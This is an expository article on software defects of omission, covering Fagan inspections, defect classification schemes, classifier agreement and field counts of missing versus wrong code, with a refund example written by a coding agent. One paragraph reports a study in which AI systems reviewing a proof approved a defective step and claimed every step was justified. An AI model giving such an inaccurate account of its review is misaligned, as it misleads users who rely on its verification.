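# Defects of omission in software and requirements inspection

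## What an omission defect is and how an inspection works

A defect in software is anything in a program, or in the documents that describe it, that someone must change before the software does what it should. Software engineers call it a defect of commission if something is present but wrong, such as a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, and a defect of omission if something is missing, such as a rule nobody wrote down, a case for which the program has no branch, or a failure that no code checks for. The terms come from the language of sin, and John D. Cook (2010) explained them to programmers through the confession in the Book of Common Prayer, in which worshippers admit both to what they have left undone and to what they ought not to have done. In an inspection, one of the older methods for finding both kinds of defect, several people with set roles read a document or program in a planned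 way before anyone tests it.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave similar definitions. A fault of commission results from an incorrect segment of existing code, such as the wrong arithmetic operator in a calculation. A fault of omission results when a programmer forgets to include something, such as the statement that would give a variable its proper value. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) studied errors that survived into working military aircraft software. It used the term "omitted logic" for code that should be present but is missing. In Glass's example, a program changes a variable along one path and does not restore its old value before another path needs it.

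IBM's inspectors also marked some defects as "extra", meaning material that nothing calls for, such as a second check for a condition that the program has already ruled out. Some defects fit both the "wrong" and "missing" categories. For example, Glass describes a program that tests one condition where it should test two. A reader can call that line wrong or the second condition missing, and Glass allowed a single error to count in more than one category.

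### A refund feature with three things missing

Suppose that an online shop wants refunds in its order system. Its requirements document, the text that sets out what the software must do, has one sentence on the matter: support staff can refund a paid order, in full or in part. The shop gives the job to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. As Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe the usual course of such work, the agent explores the existing code, makes its edits, runs some checks and hands back a change with a confident summary, and the user has to decide whether the change does what the user asked. The change often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change with its description, which someone reviews before it joins the main program. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, a display of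 the lines that the change adds and removes. Here the diff adds five:

```
def refund(order):
    payment = find_payment(order)
    provider.send_back(payment.id, payment.amount)
    order.status = "refunded"
    save(order)
```

The code finds the customer's payment, asks the payment provider (the company that handles the shop's card transactions) to return the whole amount, marks the order as refunded and saves it. This works for most refunds. But staff cannot enter a smaller amount, so they cannot make partial refunds. The code also does not compare the total refunded with the amount paid, so if an employee clicks twice on an order of 80 euros, the shop sends back 160 unless the provider refuses. And if the provider does not answer, the code has no instructions for finding out whether the money moved. Guo and colleagues define an omission in an agent's change as a missing branch, implementation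 or check. The refund code lacks an implementation of partial refunds, a check on the total refunded and a branch for when the provider does not answer.

### Missing relative to what

The five lines also lack a French translation and a scheme for loyalty points, but no reviewer would report either as a defect. An absence is a defect only relative to a reference, which is whatever determines what should be there. If the shop refunded only whole orders, the lack of partial refunds would not be a defect. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), which made inspection widely known, counts as an error any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents "expected or previously specified results". The reference can therefore be a written specification or an expectation that may never have been written down.

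For partial refunds, the reference is a stated requirement, because the request includes the words "or in part". A reviewer can find the omission by comparing the request with the diff, without knowing anything about shops.

The limit on the total rests on knowledge of the domain. Few people would write down that a shop should not refund more than it was paid, but any bookkeeper would expect it. Convention can also serve as an unwritten reference, as when every other payment function in a program writes to an audit log and the new one does not. References of this sort leave more room for dispute. The programmer can reply that nobody asked for a limit, and some shops do refund slightly more than the price as a gesture of goodwill, so the reviewer may have to ask the person who made the request. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues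 instructed people reading a requirements document as testers to consider, among other things, whether a requirement makes sense given what they know about the application.

A third reference, the list of things that can fail, covers the silent provider. Requirements documents tend to describe success. In StickyMinds' *Testing What You Can't See*, a tester recalled working on many data programs at an insurance company and never seeing a requirements document that covered what to do if the database was down, although most of the testing relied on those documents. Sometimes the list exists elsewhere. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can return a fatal error, a recoverable error, or success. The calling code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Anyone who compares this code with the three possible results can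 see that it doesn't handle the recoverable error, but the code looks complete on its own.

Omissions can also enter at different stages of the work. Marick (2000), in *Faults of Omission*, distinguished coding, design and requirements omissions. The missing partial refunds are a coding omission, since the request includes them and the code does not. The limit and the silent provider are missing from the request itself, so a reviewer who compares the code with the request will find nothing wrong on either point.

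Written rules for when a piece of work is finished can record expectations that people would otherwise keep in their heads. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) defines a defect as a failure to satisfy the "exit criteria" of the stage that produced the work, including any defect in operation that a customer could report. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for the company's customers, includes sample criteria. For example, before a detailed design counts as complete, the designer must specify the values that the program passes to each outside routine and the codes that it expects back. Under that rule, a refund design that didn't specify the provider's possible answers would be defective before anyone wrote code.

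### Fagan's inspection

Fagan moved from hardware engineering to software in 1971. In hardware, an error in silicon meant scrapping the faulty pieces and rerunning the batch. He had formed teams of engineers to examine hardware designs after testing and before production, and they found many defects that the tests had missed. At IBM he tried the same with programs, and by his account colleagues ridiculed him for it. Over three and a half years, he and his team varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results, and kept what worked.

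An inspection team normally has four members: a moderator, the designer, the coder who turned the design into a program, and a tester. The moderator schedules the work, runs the meeting and reports the results, and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. If one person both designed and coded the program, that person acts as the designer and a coder from a similar project acts as the coder. An inspection begins only when the author considers the material complete. For code, this means after the first clean compilation, when the computer can translate the program without finding formal errors.

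| Step | Who takes part | What they do | Rate for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Designer and team | The designer explains the area and the design | Not necessary for code |
| Preparation | Each member alone | Study the material, its intent and its logic | 125 lines an hour |
| Meeting | Whole team | A reader paraphrases the material; the team looks for errors | 150 lines an hour |
| Rework | Author | Correct every error on the list | 16 hours per 1,000 lines |
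| Follow-up | Moderator | Check that the author has resolved every issue | No rate given |

The rates are from IBM's tables for systems programming (operating systems and similar software) and exclude comment lines. At these speeds, each member needs nearly two and a half hours to prepare for a 300-line module, and the team needs two hours to discuss it. Inspections of ordinary business programs went faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspecting a program written in COBOL covered 539 lines of code an hour in its meetings. IBM's manual adds a planning step before the five, in which the moderator distributes the material and sets the dates.

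In preparation, the inspectors also study the types of error that recent inspections have found most often, along with checklists of clues for spotting them. Fagan regarded this step mainly as education and reported that people found far fewer errors in it than in the meeting. Later experiments cast doubt on the meeting's advantage. Basili and colleagues had too few subjects to compare real teams, so they had each person read alone. To support that choice, they cite three studies in which meetings had little effect on how many of the defects were found.

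In the meeting, a reader chosen by the moderator paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The higher-level documents, such as the specifications, must be in the room. As soon as the team recognises an error, the moderator notes it, classifies it as major or minor and as missing, wrong or extra, and moves on without looking for a solution. Fagan found that teams tire after about two hours, so he limited sessions to that length. IBM preferred paraphrasing to reading verbatim because it keeps the listeners alert and lets the author hear whether others can understand the work. The manual also advises against making the developer the reader, because the developer's own interpretation could hide an error. At a code inspection, the designer usually reads.

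The author then does the rework. In the follow-up, the moderator checks each correction. If the author has reworked more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspects it again.

The checklists deal with absence more directly than any other part of the process. Fagan's published extract from the checklist for design logic has fourteen questions under "Missing", four under "Wrong" and one under "Extra". Two of the fourteen are "Are All Constants Defined?" and "If a Keyword Has Many Unique Values, Are They All Checked?" IBM's longer version adds "After a linkage, should a return code be tested?" (a linkage is a call from one piece of program to another). An inspector who asked this last question about the refund code would be led straight to the provider's unanswered call. No question on the list leads to partial refunds, because a general checklist cannot contain one shop's particular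 requirements. Questions that begin "Are all" also depend on the inspector knowing what "all" includes.

Fagan later dropped the checklists. He wrote in 2002 that software tools could find many of the items on them, and he wanted inspectors to focus on defects that testers or customers would otherwise find.

IBM's manual also recommends that inspectors of a detailed design concentrate on omissions and inspectors of code on what is wrong. This is sensible if the design inspection catches the omissions, but the code inspection offers limited protection against any it misses. The team compares the code with the design statement by statement, so if both lack a branch for a provider that does not respond, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

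### Why line-by-line reading does not reveal an absence

A reviewer who checks the refund code line by line finds all five lines correct. If the third line passed the order's number where the provider needs the payment's number, the reviewer could point to the mistake, but there is no line to point to for the missing limit. Even Fagan's rule that the reader must take every branch covers only branches that exist.

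Testing has the same weakness if the tester starts from the code. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. In the Google Testing Blog's example, two tests, one for the fatal error and one for success, reach 100 percent coverage, but only a third test, for the recoverable error, exposes the bug. Cook said that a programmer who did not think to program something is unlikely to think of a test for it. He recommended a fresh pair of eyes, or having one person write the code and another the tests. One of his readers objected that writing the tests before the code had helped a good deal with error conditions. Cook agreed that this order could help, because a tester who writes tests after the code tends to use the code as the list of things to test.

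The notation also affects how easy an omission is to notice. Another of Cook's readers compared opening a file in Erlang and in Python. Erlang programmers commonly write out the successful result as one labelled case, which makes a missing error case fairly obvious. In Python, the same job takes two plain lines that look finished. A diff helps even less, because a file that the agent should have changed but didn't does not appear in it.

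The reviewer therefore has to supply the expectation. It can come from a checklist or a list of possible failures, or the reviewer can construct it from the documents. In the procedure of Basili and colleagues, testers write a test for each requirement and ask, as they go, whether they have all the information they need. A reviewer who did this for the shop would soon try to refund 30 euros of an 80-euro order and find no way to specify the amount. The reviewer can also start from the code. In Basili and Selby's "code reading by stepwise abstraction", the reader works out what each small part does, combines the parts into a statement of what the whole program does, and then compares that statement with the specification. For the refund code, the statement would be something like "returns the entire payment and marks the order as refunded", which omits the partial refunds required by "in full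 or in part".

A strong expectation can also hide the gap, if the reader supplies the missing piece without noticing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes this in AI systems that reviewed a mathematical proof with one defective step. The systems that approved the proof had restated that step with the condition used in the standard argument instead of the weaker one on the page, so their version no longer contained the defect. They also asserted that every step had a justification, although the defective step was the only one that had none. The paper offers "recognition substituting for verification" as an interpretation, not as an established mechanism. Paraphrasing in an inspection meeting carries a similar risk. A programmer who meant to handle the provider's silence may well explain the code as though it does so, which is a good reason for IBM's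 advice about the reader.

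## How defect classifications count what is missing

The main schemes for classifying defects treat omissions differently. In some, "missing" is a second label that any type of defect can have. In others, it is a separate class, alongside unclear or contradictory statements. The schemes also differ in who assigns the label and whether that person has seen the repair.

### Labels for code

The moderator of a Fagan inspection marks each error as missing, wrong or extra, and also gives it a type, such as logic or external linkages. The two labels are independent, so omissions appear under nearly every type. IBM's manual includes a sample analysis of 348 errors from code inspections, of which 123 were missing items. Thirty of these, about a quarter, were missing comments or gaps in prologues (the descriptions at the head of a program), which do not affect how the program runs.

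The moderator assigns both labels before anyone has worked out a correction. IBM's later scheme reverses the order. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, have the programmer who corrects a defect choose its type, and the correction determines the choice. "Orthogonal" means that the classes should not overlap. Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) has eight types:

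- Function: a significant capability or an important interface is affected, and the correction should require a formal design change.
- Algorithm: the programmer can reimplement a procedure or local data structure without a design change.
- Checking: the program fails to validate data properly before using it.
- Assignment: a few lines need correcting, such as those that set a starting value.
- Interface: components call each other or pass data incorrectly.
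- Timing/serialization, build/package/merge, and documentation: these cover shared resources, version control and written material.

For every defect type, the programmer also adds a qualifier, which records whether something was missing or incorrect. The 1992 version has no "extra" option. According to AgileConnection, the person who supplies the fix enters the qualifier when closing the defect.

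Chillarege and colleagues preferred to classify defects by their repair because the repair has just happened. Asking programmers at which stage a defect arose, they argued, collects opinions. They wanted to use the defect types to find problems in the development process. In one pilot, function defects grew to almost half of the total in the last period, which suggested another design review instead of more testing. But a chart of types does not separate omissions from other defects, because a missing capability and a badly built one both count as function defects.

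João Duraes and Henrique Madeira needed finer distinctions because they wanted to put realistic faults into programs to test whether systems could tolerate them, and imitating an omission takes a different edit from imitating a wrong expression. In *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* (2003), they started from ODC and added the programming construct involved and whether it was missing, wrong or extraneous. A construct is any building block of a programming language, such as a statement, an expression or a function call.

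*Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, describes the classification of 668 faults in twelve open-source programs. The analysts read the patches that corrected each program after its release. They assigned each fault an ODC type, decided whether the construct was missing, wrong or extraneous, and then sorted the faults into specific patterns such as "missing function call". They assumed that the requirements were correct, so if the shop patched in a limit on refunds, this method would record a fault in the code, even though the request never mentioned a limit.

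### Labels for requirements

A requirements document has no programming constructs, so schemes for classifying its defects describe faults in the text. Shull, Feldmann and colleagues (2007) proposed one for inspections at NASA in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*. Its main classes are completeness (a missing requirement or other piece of information), correctness, consistency and clarity, and it also has classes for compliance with standards and for testability. Experimenters often call much the same four main classes omission, incorrect fact, inconsistency and ambiguity.

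Here an inspector has to choose between "missing" and "unclear", which can be hard. The shop's request allows staff to refund "a paid order". Does that include an order already refunded? One inspector could file the question under clarity, while another could file it under completeness because the document lacks a rule on repeat refunds.

The NASA scheme for designs and code has no completeness class. Its "checking" class covers both inadequate checks for error conditions and inappropriate responses to them, so a reader cannot separate absent checks from faulty responses.

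### The refund omissions under each scheme

The table applies the definitions to the three omissions in the refund code. Some of the types are open to argument.

| Omission | Fagan's categories | ODC | Missing, wrong or extraneous construct | NASA requirements classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refunds | Missing, or wrong (the amount sent) | Function, missing | Missing or wrong, depending on the repair | No defect in the request |
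| Limit on the total | Missing | Checking, missing | Missing, under checking or algorithm | Completeness |
| Silent provider | Missing | Checking or interface, missing | Missing, under algorithm | Completeness |

Partial refunds cause the most disagreement. The request includes them, so an inspection of the requirements has nothing to report. In the code, a programmer could make a start by changing two lines:

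```
def refund(order, amount):
    provider.send_back(payment.id, amount)
```

An analyst who saw only the second change could record the defect as a wrong value passed to a function. If the shop also built a new screen for staff to enter the amount, the same defect would look like a missing module.

The limit counts as missing in every scheme that covers it, but its type depends on how the programmer writes the check. Duraes and colleagues classify a missing "if" as a checking fault, and a missing "if" together with the statements it controls as an algorithm fault. A programmer who wraps the existing refund lines in a condition therefore corrects a checking fault, while one who adds a condition that stops the refund and displays an error corrects an algorithm fault. Researchers in two studies could count the same number of omissions but different numbers of missing checks.

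An incomplete condition, like the one in Glass's example, can count as either wrong or missing. Suppose a later version of the program allows a refund `if order.paid`, when the line should read `if order.paid and not order.refunded`. Fagan's scheme leaves the choice to the inspector. Duraes and colleagues count a missing part of a logical condition as a missing construct. But a tool that classified repairs by the lines in the diff would probably report a change to existing code, because the repair removes one line and adds another.

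### Repair or symptom

Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies* defines a defect as a deviation from the most similar correct document, so it in effect classifies defects by the smallest repair. This works well for the incomplete condition, because the nearest correct version has one more clause, but less well for partial refunds, where a small substitution can make a missing feature look like a wrong value.

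A defect's symptom can suggest that code is wrong when the repair shows that code was missing, or the reverse. If a double click refunds an order twice, the bookkeeper reports a wrong amount, but the repair adds a missing check. If refunds are absent from the monthly accounts because someone misspelled "refunded" in the code, the bookkeeper reports missing refunds, but the repair corrects one word.

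*Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2005) describes how ODC separates the failure view of a defect from the fault view. Testers record the failure view, which covers the defect's effect and its trigger, the circumstance that brought it to light. Developers record the fault view, which includes the defect's type, the missing/incorrect qualifier and whether the repair added, deleted or changed something. Triggers can also involve omissions. In a design review, they include looking for missing sections and for rare situations that the design does not address. Chillarege and colleagues thought that looking for rare situations required a great deal of experience.

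Glass defined omitted logic by comparing the code with the problem it had to solve, rather than by the symptom or the smallest repair. Logic was omitted if the code was less complex than the problem required. By that test, the refund code omits logic for partial refunds, even if the correction changes only a few lines.

### How well classifiers agree

El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, tested whether inspectors at a German company chose the same type for the same defect. Two pairs, drawn from three people, inspected a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. They classified defects independently before each meeting, using eleven types adapted from ODC.

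The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes match by luck. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels and P<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance,

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa measures how much two inspectors agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If they match on 80 percent of defects when chance alone would give 40 percent, kappa is 0.67. The two pairs scored 0.66 and 0.82, and El Emam and Wieczorek regard anything above 0.6 as good. Developers had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and merging the two types raised the lower score to 0.73. These scores cover only the 140 of the 605 defects that both members of a pair had found. When the researchers simulated labels for the rest, kappa almost never fell to 0.6.

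Novices did worse in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, by Falessi and Cantone. After six hours of training, 112 second-year students classified the defects in 24 short pieces of code. Each piece had one defect, which the experimenters had put in, and comments showing the correction. On average, 69 percent of the students chose the most popular type for a defect, and the chance that two students chose different types was 43 percent. The share choosing the most popular type ranged from 48 percent for algorithm defects to 83 percent for checking defects. The missing refund limit can be either type, depending on the repair.

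Falessi and Cantone also mention a 2004 study by Henningsson and Wohlin, in which eight graduates with little experience of classification sorted thirty defects. It too suggested that the choice of type may be subjective.

Neither the German study nor the student experiment measured agreement on whether something was missing or incorrect. That choice has fewer options than choosing a defect type and may be easier, but two careful people could still reasonably disagree about a condition that lacks a clause, since one could call the clause missing and the other could call the condition incorrect. The kappa scores for defect types therefore do not give a margin of error for a percentage of omissions.

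### What the Jet Propulsion Laboratory left out

An organisation can also collect the label but not keep it in a usable form. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adopted a version of Fagan's inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from the first three years, only 34 of them of code. The inspection forms recorded each defect's severity, its checklist category and whether it was missing, wrong or extra, but the laboratory left the missing/wrong/extra label out of its database. Kelly and colleagues considered the label less critical to the institution, though they found it a useful guide during rework.

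The checklist categories alone don't give a count of omissions. "Completeness" was one of the five most common categories, but inspectors could also have filed a missing error check under logic or reliability, and a missing feature under functionality. The completeness figure therefore probably understates the share of omissions, and a proper count would require going back to the forms.

The laboratory's figures also exclude defects that arose before the phase under inspection. When inspectors found a defect in an earlier, higher-level document, they recorded an "open issue" and passed it to the board that approved changes. Kelly and colleagues did not learn the board's decisions in time for their analysis, so they did not track these issues. If inspectors of the refund code had noticed that the request set no limit and did not cover a provider that failed to respond, both omissions could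 have been recorded as open issues and left out of the count.

### Comparing two published percentages

Suppose an inspection of the shop's code finds ten defects: the three refund omissions, two conditions that each lack a clause, one missing comment, and four wrong values. A team that counts every absence as an omission reports 60 percent omissions. A team that classifies the conditions as wrong code and ignores comments reports three omissions among nine defects, or 33 percent. If the second team also excludes the two gaps in the request, it reports one omission among seven defects, or 14 percent.

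No standard settles these choices. The *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* from the engineering association IEEE (2010) makes the attributes of a defect mandatory but the values of those attributes optional, so that organisations can adapt them. IEEE has listed the standard as inactive since March 2020. Before comparing two percentages, a reader needs to check five things:

1. Find out what counts as missing, especially for incomplete conditions and absent parameters. If a defect can belong to two categories, the shares may add up to more than 100 percent.
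2. Find out who assigned the label and what that person had seen: an inspector's description, a customer's complaint or a finished repair.
3. Make the totals match. Duraes and colleagues had no data on timing faults, so before comparing their distribution of ODC types with an earlier study's, they removed timing faults from the earlier figures and recalculated the percentages. Comments, spelling mistakes and "extra" material need the same treatment.
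4. Compare like documents, and check whether the study assumed that the requirements were correct. A study that does so has no separate place for an omission that began in the requirements.
5. Look for translated categories. Shull and colleagues gathered 6,110 defects from three NASA sources that used different labels. For requirements, they moved one source's "reliability", "data usage" and "interface" defects into completeness, on the assumption that such problems usually involve something missing. A completeness percentage calculated after that step partly reflects the assumption.

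## How common omissions are in project defect records

Researchers who have classified the defects in project records as something missing or something wrong found that omissions made up between 30 and about 65 percent. The records are inspectors' forms, customers' failure reports and programmers' patches from ordinary work, so the defects are real. But the share of omissions depends on who was looking for defects and at what stage, and on how the researchers applied their labels.

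### Counts from inspections

IBM published its analysis of 348 errors found in code inspections as a model for the reports that a company's inspection coordinator would compile. Of these, 123 (35 percent) were missing items, 185 (53 percent) were wrong items and 40 (11 percent) were extra items. Without the errors in comments and prologues, 93 of the remaining 273 (34 percent) were missing items.

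Missing items made up 40 percent of the design errors and 36 percent of the logic errors, but only 12 percent (3 of 25) of the errors in the use of data areas, the storage a program sets aside for its values.

The manual gives no count for inspections of detailed designs, but it reports that, in users' experience, most of the problems found were omissions. If that is right, omissions fall from over half of the problems found in design inspections to about a third in code inspections. The drop could mean that the design inspections had already removed many omissions, or that the code inspectors, whom IBM told to concentrate on what was wrong, overlooked those that remained.

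Fagan gives a partial count of omissions for a program at the insurer Aetna. Two programmers wrote it in COBOL, in eight modules totaling 4,439 lines. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines. About half were logic errors, and Fagan noted that most of these were missing rather than incorrect design. Missing logic alone therefore made up more than a quarter of the errors found, and any omissions among the other errors would raise the share.

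### Errors that survived into service

Glass wanted to know which errors escape reviews and tests and appear only once the software is in use, because these are the most expensive to correct and, in an aircraft, can kill people. He studied two military systems already in operation. Project A had 150 programmers at its peak and about half a million instructions; project B had 30 programmers and about 100,000 instructions. Each error had a problem report that described the symptom, explained what was wrong inside the program, and noted the correction.

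Glass read the handwritten reports on the 100 most recent errors from each project. He created categories as he read, adding a new one whenever an error did not fit an existing one, because he feared that established classification schemes might not suit errors of this kind. He acknowledged that the result therefore depended partly on his own judgement.

| Category | Project A | Project B | Total |
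|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted logic | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Failure to reset data | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Error caused by an earlier correction | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Documentation wrong, software correct | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Inadequate requirements | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Error in a temporary patch | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong comment in the code | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| "If" statement too simple | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Reference to the wrong variable | 6 | 4 | 10 |
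| Failure to give data a starting value | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The table leaves out data alignment errors (7), timing errors (6) and many rarer categories. The rows overlap. Glass explained that failures to reset data are almost always cases of omitted logic, as are "if" statements that are too simple and missing starting values, so adding those 39 tallies to the 60 would count many errors twice.

Omitted logic was by far the largest category, at 30 percent of the 200 errors. Wrong documentation or comments accounted for 27 tallies. If none of those errors was also tallied under omitted logic, omitted logic's share of the other 173 errors would be 35 percent, the same as in IBM's code inspections.

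Glass thought programmers made these errors because they had failed to grasp the whole problem. In a large system, many pieces of data and logic affect one another, and a programmer who loses track of one connection writes a condition with too few clauses or leaves a variable with an old value. On one of the forms, an analyst gave the cause as "insufficient brain power applied during design". Glass believed reviews by colleagues, careful reading by the programmer and rigorous tests based on full specifications could catch such errors early, but he doubted people could easily sustain the necessary concentration.

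Glass concluded that omitted logic dominates persistent errors. The tallies support this for the late errors in two systems, but they do not establish that an omission is more likely than another error to persist, because Glass did not examine the errors that reviewers and testers had found earlier. Suppose a project's programmers made 1,000 errors, of which 200 survived into service, and 60 of the survivors were omitted logic, as in Glass's sample. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the number of omissions among the 800 errors found earlier.

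| Omitted logic among the 800 early errors | Share of omitted-logic errors that survived | Share of other errors that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (10 percent) | 60 of 140, or 43 percent | 140 of 860, or 16 percent |
| 240 (30 percent) | 60 of 300, or 20 percent | 140 of 700, or 20 percent |
| 400 (50 percent) | 60 of 460, or 13 percent | 140 of 540, or 26 percent |

Omissions are much more persistent than other errors in the first case, equally persistent in the second, and less persistent in the third. Glass's late errors look the same in all three cases.

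Glass also used "persistent" loosely, counting any error that was among the latest found in a system already in operation. Programmers had introduced some of these while correcting older errors, but he kept the new errors in the sample on the grounds that they cost just as much.

### Faults that programmers corrected in released software

The highest share of omissions comes from the open-source patches that Duraes and colleagues classified in a study first published in 2006. Of 668 faults that programmers corrected after release, 429 were missing constructs (64 percent), 221 were wrong constructs (33 percent) and 18 were extraneous constructs. The researchers had expected few extraneous constructs, since programmers are more likely to forget something than to write something unnecessary.

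Their breakdown by type shows where the missing code belonged:

| Type of fault | All faults | Missing constructs | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 268 | 222 | 83 percent |
| Checking | 167 | 113 | 68 percent |
| Function | 41 | 21 | 51 percent |
| Assignment | 143 | 62 | 43 percent |
| Interface | 49 | 11 | 22 percent |

The high figure for algorithm faults reflects missing pieces of code rather than missing whole algorithms. In 80 cases programmers had left out an "if" together with the statements it controls, and in 71 they had left out a function call.

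The share of faults that were missing constructs also varied widely between programs. Vim, a text editor, accounted for 249 of the 668 faults, and 63 percent of those were missing constructs. Among the six programs with more than 50 faults, the share ranged from 44 percent for Joe, another text editor, to 82 percent for ScummVM, which runs old adventure games.

Basso, Moraes and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*, repeated the analysis on six Java programs, including the web server Tomcat and the file-sharing program Azureus. They compared successive releases, used the lists of changes to identify corrections, and classified 574 faults. They did not publish overall totals for missing, wrong and extraneous constructs, but their lists of the most frequent and the newly defined fault types contain 304 missing, 172 wrong and 15 extraneous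 ones. These lists omit the other 83 faults, so missing constructs made up between 53 and 67 percent of the total.

Missing functionality was the most frequent fault type in the Java programs, with 87 faults. It made up 15 percent of the total, against 3 percent in the earlier study, whose programs Basso and colleagues describe as C applications. They suspected that the share was higher because Java divides programs into many small units, so corrections more often require new methods (Java's term for functions). Another possible explanation is that the researchers compared whole releases, which contain improvements as well as corrections, and could have mistaken some improvements for corrections of missing functionality. Without these 87 faults, the missing share would be between 45 and 62 percent.

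Eldh, Punnekkat and colleagues (2007), in *Component Testing Is Not Enough*, found a lower share of omissions at the telecommunications company Ericsson. They studied part of its middleware, the layer of software between the operating system and the applications, from 2003 to 2006. Testers and customers had filed thousands of trouble reports, and the researchers chose 362 whose corrections they could find through a label in the code. They then removed duplicates, change requests, problems with assembling the software and other reports that did not lead to a fault in the code. This left 204 code faults, of which 78 (38 percent) were omissions. The next largest class, errors in calculations and logical expressions, had 28.

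The 204 faults exclude 39 reports that were too difficult to classify because programmers had rewritten so much of the code that nobody could isolate the correction. These rewrites may well have added something missing, but they may also have replaced something wrong. If each of the 39 reports stood for one fault, the share of omissions would be between 32 and 48 percent. The paper's summary attributes most faults to missing or superfluous code, but these two classes account for only 95 of the 204, or 47 percent.

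Eldh and colleagues argued that programmers who test one component at a time cannot find such faults, probably because the specifications are inadequate or the programmers do not know enough about the surrounding code. As evidence, they noted that many corrections changed several files. However, this was true of 36 percent of the omissions and 33 percent of the other faults, so it does little to distinguish omissions. Inadequate specifications are a plausible cause, but the original designers were not available to explain how each fault had arisen.

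### Faults in the requirements

All the field studies so far describe omissions in code, even when the gap began in the requirements. In *Exploring the missing link*, Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012) traced failures back to the stage where the fault arose, but their data, like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's, are not classified by whether something was missing or wrong.

One study examined a NASA mission with 21 large software components, over 8,000 files and about 2.2 million lines of code. Over almost ten years, staff had recorded and resolved 1,257 cases in which the software failed to meet a requirement or would have failed without intervention. The project's analysts assigned each case a single root cause. Requirements faults caused 429 cases (34 percent), coding faults 424 (34 percent), integration faults 279 (22 percent) and design faults 69 (5 percent).

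The analysts traced each error back to the earliest cause they could find. If a coding error resulted from a missing requirement, they recorded a requirements fault, whereas Duraes and colleagues would have recorded missing code. The 34 percent is not an estimate of omissions, because requirements can be wrong as well as missing, and the coding faults must include omissions too.

Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova also recorded what each fix changed. For 251 of the 429 requirements faults (59 percent), the fix changed only requirements documents. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had caught most requirements faults before coding. They gave the example of a missing requirement, which only has to be written down if staff find it early but also has to be coded if they find it after release. A researcher who reads only code patches would see only the late repair. Another 41 requirements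 faults led to changes in the code alone, and such a researcher would probably classify these as ordinary coding faults.

Glass put only 11 of the 200 errors in his sample in the category of inadequate requirements, and 10 of those came from project A. All the errors in his sample came from the end of the process, which may account for part of the difference. In the NASA mission, too, failures in orbit differed from those on the ground. Only 42 of the 1,257 failures occurred in orbit, and coding faults caused 53 percent of those 42. Changing requirements documents alone resolved 12 percent of the failures in orbit, compared with 40 percent of the earlier ones.

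### The counts side by side

| Source | Material | How the defects came to light | Defects | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Code; sample analysis | Code inspections | 348 | 123 (35 percent) |
| Fagan | One COBOL program at Aetna | Design and code inspections | 38 per 1,000 lines | More than a quarter, from logic errors alone |
| Glass | Two military aircraft systems | Problem reports on software in operation | 200 | 60 (30 percent), overlapping categories |
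| Duraes and colleagues | Twelve open-source programs | Patches after release | 668 | 429 (64 percent) |
| Basso and colleagues | Six Java programs | Corrections between releases | 574 | 304 to 387 (53 to 67 percent) |
| Eldh and colleagues | Ericsson middleware | Trouble reports from testers and customers | 204 | 78 (38 percent) |
| Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova | One NASA mission | Reviews, tests and operation | 1,257 | No count; 34 percent arose in requirements |

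Part of the gap between Ericsson's 38 percent and the 64 percent for open-source programs comes from how the studies classified faults. In the Ericsson study, omission was one class among eight, and a variable without a starting value counted as a data fault. Duraes and colleagues allowed any type of fault to be classified as missing. If they had put their 62 missing assignments and 11 missing function parameters into other classes, their share would have been 53 percent. This is still well above Ericsson's share, so the rest of the gap must come from the programs, the way people found the faults, or judgements about individual corrections.

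The differences between projects within a study are just as large. Omitted logic made up 36 percent of the errors in one of Glass's systems and 24 percent in the other, and the open-source programs differed by almost 40 percentage points. A team that wants to know its share of omissions would do better to label a hundred of its own corrections than to use a figure from the table.

The rows also cannot replace the comparison group that Glass lacked, because they cover different programs and use different classification schemes. Glass's 30 percent in operation, compared with IBM's 35 percent at code inspection, suggests that omissions persist no more than other errors. The 64 percent for released open-source programs suggests that they persist much more. Settling the question would require one project that labelled its defects as missing or wrong from the first inspection through to operation.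 The NASA data come closest, since they separate failures before and after release, but they don't label them as missing or wrong.

### Omissions that never enter the record

A project's records contain only the defects that someone found and wrote down. If *p* is the true share of omissions among all the defects in a program, *a* the chance that an omission ends up in the records, and *b* the same chance for any other defect, then on average

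recorded share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

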